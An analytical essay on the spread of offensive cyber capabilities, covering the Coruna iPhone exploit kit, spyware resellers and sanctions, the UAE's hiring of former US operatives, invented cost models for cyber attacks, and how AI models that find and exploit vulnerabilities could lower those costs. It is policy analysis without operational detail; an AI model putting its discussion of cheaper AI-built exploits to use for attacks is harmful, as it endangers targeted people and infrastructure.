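Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, had at least three very different users in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits in five complete chains, which work on versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a surveillance vendor's customer was using it against carefully chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on Ukrainian websites to attack selected visitors. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake finance and cryptocurrency sites to attack any vulnerable iPhone that loaded them and steal from digital wallets.

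Each new user of the kit was less selective than the one before. This is to be expected, since people who buy exploits that will soon stop working have little reason to be careful. Apple had patched one of the main flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, so the customer in February was already using at least one N-day. The later users were hacking people who hadn't updated their phones, which is why old exploits still have a resale value.

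Google doesn't know how the Coruna kit changed hands but suspects an active second-hand market. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm iVerify sees similarities with earlier tools from hackers affiliated with the US government. Similar code could mean a leak, a sale or a shared developer, so it is weak evidence of Coruna's origin. There is better evidence that the kit spread. This has lasting effects because its users acquired techniques for getting past Apple's defences, which they can combine with flaws found later.

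### Whether controls change behaviour

In 2017 Smeets, Robert Morgus and Trey Herr wrote a memo on countering the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities. Export controls were already the main international tool. In 2013 the roughly 40 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates such controls, had agreed to cover intrusion software. Licensing can restrain companies with offices, staff and a reputation to protect, but it does much less to stop a researcher who can send an exploit in an encrypted message.

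Intermediaries also help companies avoid trade restrictions. According to Roberts and colleagues, the spyware vendor QuaDream set up a reseller in 2017 to sell its products outside Israel and get around EU export controls. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it obtained Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from Intellexa through a chain of two companies, the second a Swiss firm operating from the British Virgin Islands.

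Britain and France lead the Pall Mall Process, an effort to agree on rules for the trade. Its 2025 Code of Practice for States is voluntary. Roberts and colleagues object that the code groups brokers, resellers and distributors together and pays little attention to what each does. They want governments to make intermediaries disclose their suppliers, investors and parent companies before bidding for contracts, and to offer certified firms faster licensing. These measures might work on firms that want American or British business, but a one-person broker with a few trusted contacts and customers elsewhere could ignore them.

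There is little sign so far that sanctions have stopped spyware vendors. The United States sanctioned Intellexa in 2024. The company was still supplying spyware in late 2025, when Google warned that Predator users had apparently targeted several hundred accounts, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025). Vendors might have grown even faster without sanctions, however.

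On the day of Williams's sentencing in February 2026, the United States sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner and several associates. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), these were the first sanctions under a law against the theft of American trade secrets. They may scare off some foreign sellers and banks, but they are unlikely to put the broker out of business while the Russian government remains a customer. Williams's sentence of seven years and three months may have more effect, because it gives other insiders at Western companies a reason not to sell.

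Access to the American market could be a stronger incentive. A 2023 executive order bars US agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks or risks of misuse by foreign governments, so a vendor with a bad record could lose a rich customer. NSO issued a transparency report for 2025, perhaps with such customers in mind, but Roberts and colleagues found that it gave no concrete details about who buys NSO's products.

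Better product security has had a more visible effect. Coruna shuts itself down if an iPhone is in Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts some features to make attacks harder, and it doesn't work on the latest version of iOS. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger defences, though they think attackers have also become better at hiding. Stronger defences make exploits more expensive to develop, and the intermediaries add their own markups. Roberts and colleagues think those markups already make the best products too expensive for smaller states.

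## How far a purchase takes the buyer

A state that can afford the best products on the market still has to use them. In *No Shortcuts*, Smeets argues that people pay too much attention to who owns and trades exploits. He thinks the PETIO elements work only in combination, and that the ingenuity of the people using the code matters most. He also doubts that the conventional arms trade is a good comparison, since what a state needs to acquire is expertise and the ability to keep it.

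The rest of the case against buying is an inference from the PETIO framework. A broker sells exploits, and a spyware vendor adds tools and the servers that control them. The buyer still has to find people, study its targets and build an organization. If Smeets is right that people matter most and exploits perhaps least, the exploits that are easiest to buy may add little to the buyer's capability compared with the other elements.

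### What the buyer still has to do

Smeets compares a cyber operation to stealing a handbag from a car, with exploits and tools as the hammer. An untargeted operation needs little else, and he told Hear This Idea that a single hacking course is enough to carry it out. But just as a better hammer doesn't help a thief find a particular car, better tools don't help an attacker find a particular target at a set time.

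Phones are an important exception. A dissident's iPhone is much like millions of others, so a vendor can build most of the attack before anyone has chosen the target. Power stations differ far more from one another, and an attacker has to understand the equipment as well as the computers. Even experienced attackers fail at this. When an interviewer brought up Sandworm's unsuccessful attempt on Ukraine's grid after the full-scale invasion, Smeets replied that operations fail all the time, at every stage.

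Smeets also compares hackers to magicians. Someone who steals a trick may perform it as well as its inventor, but the inventor is the better magician because the audience will eventually work the trick out and the inventor can come up with another. Similarly, a government that buys its offensive cyber capability has to go back to the seller when what it bought stops working.

Training their own operators takes longer than some governments expected. Smeets says that some thought a six-week programme would be enough, while others have concluded that training takes at least a year. A curriculum is hard to write because many of the best hackers learned partly by playing around when they were young. Military culture also makes training harder, since armed forces like predictable routines and hacking often depends on doing something unexpected.

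Money helps more with practice facilities. According to Smeets, many European cyber ranges cost a couple of million, while the US Army was investing a billion in one. But he rates practice on any range below the combat experience of Russian units.

Buying cyber capability does little to loosen the legal limits on using it. Smeets sorts states by their resources and by how tightly law and ethics restrict their operations. Russia and North Korea both have few restrictions, but North Korea has small resources and Russia has large ones. He calls states with small resources and tight restrictions "paper tigers", including the Netherlands and many other European countries. He argues that tight restrictions prevent even a state with plenty of resources from achieving strategic effects. The Dutch command, which is not allowed to operate in peacetime, could therefore buy a great deal and still be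 unable to prepare properly. A purchase should do more for a government with few restrictions.

### What a cyber weapon costs

In 2016, when people worried that the Islamic State might acquire cyber weapons, Smeets asked whether they were getting cheaper. Smeets, in *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?*, described four processes that reduce costs:

- Attackers make fewer mistakes with practice. Shamoon, the malware that wiped 30,000 workstations at Saudi Aramco in 2012, contained at least four significant coding errors, and later Iranian malware seemed more careful.
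- Developers standardize their work and specialize. US Cyber Command had 133 teams by then, so it could dedicate some to particular kinds of operation.
- They reuse and build on existing malware, as a series of wipers between 2012 and 2014 illustrates.
- Lessons from one program help with others. Researchers have linked Stuxnet to several espionage tools.

Costs also stay high because defences improve, skilled staff leave for better-paid private jobs, and code stops working, so a state has to keep producing it. Smeets gave no overall price, but he recommended copying a 2006 study that listed almost 200 tasks involved in making a first nuclear weapon.

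Most of these savings come from experience, and when a state buys a finished product, the seller gains the experience. The buyer may get a lower price but doesn't learn to make the next weapon.

Herb Lin, in *Oft-Neglected Cost Drivers of Cyber Weapons*, replied that Smeets had left out several costs. Extra copies of the same malware add no power, as extra tanks would, so nearly all the cost is in research and development. An attacker can seldom spread that cost over many targets, because a small change in a target's configuration can make the weapon useless. The attacker must also prepare access to many places in advance without knowing which ones commanders will want to attack, so most of that work may be wasted. Obeying the laws of war requires more intelligence to estimate the damage to bystanders, and some weapons need a test facility.

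Neither Smeets nor Lin put numbers on these costs, but a formula illustrates Lin's point. If development costs R, preparing access to each target costs A, and the attacker prepares k targets and attacks n, the cost per target attacked is (R + kA)/n.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a phone exploit and an attack on a power station each cost $5 million to develop. If the exploit works on 500 targets and each needs $1,000 of preparation, it costs $11,000 per target. For the power station attack, a state might spend $500,000 on preparation at each of 20 stations and then attack only one, which brings the cost of that attack to $15 million. This difference helps explain why the market sells so much phone spyware. A vendor can spread the cost of developing spyware over many customers and targets, while an attack built for one power station can be used only once.

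### The case that almost any government can buy in

Other researchers think money gets a state much further. In 2021 the Atlantic Council's *Surveillance Technology at the Fair* described a shift from a world where few states could develop offensive capabilities to a "pay-to-play" model, in which almost any government can buy them by hiring the right firm. Its list of uses includes foreign intelligence and support for traditional military forces.

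The evidence for this claim is about marketing. The researchers matched exhibitors at arms fairs with companies that had spoken at or sponsored ISSWorld, the main trade show for interception products, and found 224 companies in both groups. They judged that 75% of the companies likely to be selling interception or intrusion technology had marketed it outside their home continent. This is good evidence that sellers will deal with foreign governments, but it isn't evidence of what the customers managed to do with the products.

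DeSombre, Shires and colleagues (2021), in *Countering cyber proliferation*, make a stronger argument. They studied "Access-as-a-Service" firms, which sell ways into particular devices or data, and found that these firms offer much more than code. They divide the trade into five services, which correspond fairly well to the PETIO elements:

| Service | Closest PETIO element | NSO Group | DarkMatter and its predecessor |
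|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and writing exploits | Exploits | Buys some and develops others | Staff found flaws and reportedly bought exploits |
| Developing malware | Tools | Pegasus | Staff developed or bought malware for the targets |
| Command and control | Control infrastructure | Provides and helps maintain servers | Staff set up servers under false identities |
| Managing operations | Organization | Says that customers choose the targets | Reportedly took part in targeting decisions |
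| Training and support | People | Trains operators and sends engineers | Americans taught Emirati operatives |

For an NSO customer, choosing the target may be the only important decision left. This seriously challenges the inference that a buyer gets only exploits, tools and servers. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each reportedly paid tens of millions of dollars for NSO's Pegasus service.

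The five services leave out much of what Smeets calls preparatory infrastructure, such as maps of foreign networks, but some firms may supply that too. DeSombre and colleagues describe a Russian contractor, under the pseudonym ENFER, that tested the security of telecoms companies abroad. It reportedly used the weaknesses it found for espionage, and its staff ran some operations without officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, on site. This account relies heavily on anonymous sources. Russia also already had a capable cyber force, so the case is little evidence of what a beginner could buy.

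### How the United Arab Emirates hired its way in

The United Arab Emirates is a better test because it started with little offensive capability. According to DeSombre and colleagues, that changed only in 2008, when Richard Clarke, a former US counter-terrorism coordinator, helped set up its first cyber surveillance agency through his consulting company. From 2010 it brought in more contractors, including the American firm Cyberpoint.

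Cyberpoint's Project Raven employed mainly former US intelligence officers. The Emirati government gave them a list of targets. The Americans looked for vulnerabilities, developed or bought the software and helped with monitoring, while Emirati operatives carried out the break-ins. In 2016 the government moved the project to DarkMatter, an Emirati company, and several Cyberpoint employees moved with it.

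The Emirates had bought people and organization, the elements that seem hardest to buy. This is strong evidence that a rich state can build a working espionage service by hiring. It also fits Smeets's ranking, because the Emirates succeeded by hiring experienced staff, who could then find or buy the exploits. One operation linked to DarkMatter apparently needed no exploit. ToTok, a working chat app, passed users' conversations and locations to the Emirati government and reached five million Android downloads before Google removed it from its store.

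Hiring still took time. Eight years passed between Clarke's work and the move to DarkMatter, and the company kept recruiting foreigners afterwards. A poorer government would struggle to compete for the same people.

The case also fits awkwardly with Smeets's expectation that states will share skills more willingly than code. Under DarkMatter, Emirati operatives began targeting US citizens without telling their American colleagues. In 2021 three former US intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay more than $1.68 million to resolve criminal charges over hacking services for a foreign government. Skills can be used against the country that taught them, and export licences for software do little to stop people from taking their skills to a new employer.

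DarkMatter's founder denied that it took part in offensive hacking. Former employees and its close ties to the government point the other way.

### Phone surveillance and military effects

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, estimated in April 2026 that around 100 states had bought commercial intrusion software, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). UNN's *Britain believes 100 countries have cyberattack technologies* describes that total as more than half of the world's states.

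The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns* explains that the earlier figure covered a decade of purchases. It may therefore have included governments that no longer had a working product. If the NCSC counted the same way in 2026, its total could only rise, but 20 new buyers in three years would still be a lot.

Smeets and the Atlantic Council's researchers mostly describe different things. Smeets asks why so few military commands disrupt or destroy anything, while the best-documented purchases are for spying on phones. So there can be a hundred buyers of intrusion software and only seven states known to have carried out disruptive or destructive operations. This gap doesn't prove that Smeets is right about how difficult such operations are, though, since many of the buyers probably wanted to watch criminals or dissidents and never planned to attack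 a power grid.

Cyber espionage can support physical attacks in war. Smeets told Hear This Idea that Russian hackers got into an Android app that Ukrainian artillery units used, which could help Russia find the guns and hit them with ordinary weapons. Russia has also reportedly hacked security cameras in Ukraine, perhaps to guide its drones. A state with commercial phone spyware and decent artillery could gain a similar advantage without carrying out a cyber effect operation. The Atlantic Council is right that purchases can strengthen conventional forces in this way.

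Some disagreement remains about how good purchased capabilities are. The NCSC judged in 2023 that some commercial products rival the capabilities of state-linked hacking groups, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services*. Richard Horne, the agency's head, has told the UK Parliament that private companies are creating capabilities for states, often smaller ones, to buy. For espionage against phones, these statements are hard to reconcile with the title *No Shortcuts*. There is much less evidence of a commercial shortcut to a precise attack on industrial equipment, since the NSO and DarkMatter cases both concern surveillance.

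### What AI supplies

AI could narrow that difference by doing work that a state would otherwise hire people to do. According to American University's reviewer, Smeets discussed the benefits and dangers of AI in *No Shortcuts* and argued for introducing new techniques slowly. In his later interview with Hear This Idea, he was ambivalent about AI's effect on exploit discovery, saying that some people expected a revolution while others thought the most interesting exploits would still take the best researchers a long time.

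He worried more about criminals using AI to understand stolen data. A gang that took gigabytes of files from a company in Latin America might once not have known what they contained, especially if none of its members spoke Spanish. With AI, it can now quickly find the most damaging material and use it for extortion. A small intelligence service with purchased spyware and few linguists would benefit in the same way.

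When asked what would change his mind about AI, Smeets mentioned predictions that it would do the work of a mid-level engineer. He reasoned that anyone who can write code for a software company can write malware for a cyber command. If cyber commands often used such AI, and had suitable data and places to test the code, their operations would be qualitatively different.

AI has already gone further than that on exploits. SOFX reported that by April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than nearly all human security experts. Anthropic did not release the model publicly, but it was soon investigating a report that someone had gained unauthorized access through a third-party vendor. Restricted models may therefore leak much as restricted exploits do.

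Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. A government that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to tell a supplier what it is doing, and nobody can cancel its access.

AI now supplies much of two elements of the PETIO framework, exploits and tools. It can also replace some of the people, including developers, translators and analysts. It helps less with infrastructure, since building a replica of a plant takes real equipment and mapping a closed network takes access to it. Organization is mostly a matter of law and management. For example, the Dutch command could download an open-weight model but would still have no mandate to use it against a foreign network in peacetime.

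The effect on costs depends on which part of the work gets cheaper. The table applies two possible savings to the earlier invented examples.

| Cost per target attacked | Without AI | AI cuts development costs by 90% | AI cuts development and access costs by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | $11,000 | $2,000 | $1,100 |
| Power station | $15 million | $10.5 million | $1.5 million |

If AI only makes development cheaper, the cost of phone surveillance would fall by a far larger proportion than the cost of attacking a power station, and Smeets's distinction between easy and hard operations would become sharper. If AI also makes it cheap to get into particular facilities and learn how they work, many more states could afford the hard operations.

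The NCSC seems to expect at least some movement in this second direction. In *Cyber chief* (2026), it warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, as AI finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. But gaining access is only part of a precise attack. Western commands also need to be confident that nothing else will break, which is difficult when they can't fully explain an AI system's decisions. States that don't mind collateral damage can use such systems sooner.

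Defenders have the same models. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fix flaws in its software, and each fix may ruin an exploit that somebody has paid for. In the earlier example, a vendor with 20 customers has an exploit that costs $2 million to replace and has an 18% chance of exposure each month. If AI gives defenders a separate 20% monthly chance of finding the flaw, the vendor's monthly chance of losing the exploit rises to about 35%, and the exploit's expected life falls from about five and a half months to just under three. The vendor's expected replacement costs nearly double, from about $360,000 a month to $690,000.

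If AI also halves the cost of finding a new exploit, the vendor is roughly as well off as before. A government that bought one exploit outright is worse off, because it has no contract to replace the one it lost. Faster patching should therefore push buyers towards subscriptions, or towards using AI to find their own exploits.

Industrial equipment may change more slowly because patching it takes so long. AI can find an old flaw in a power station's equipment in time for the next patch, but the station stays vulnerable until somebody installs the patch.
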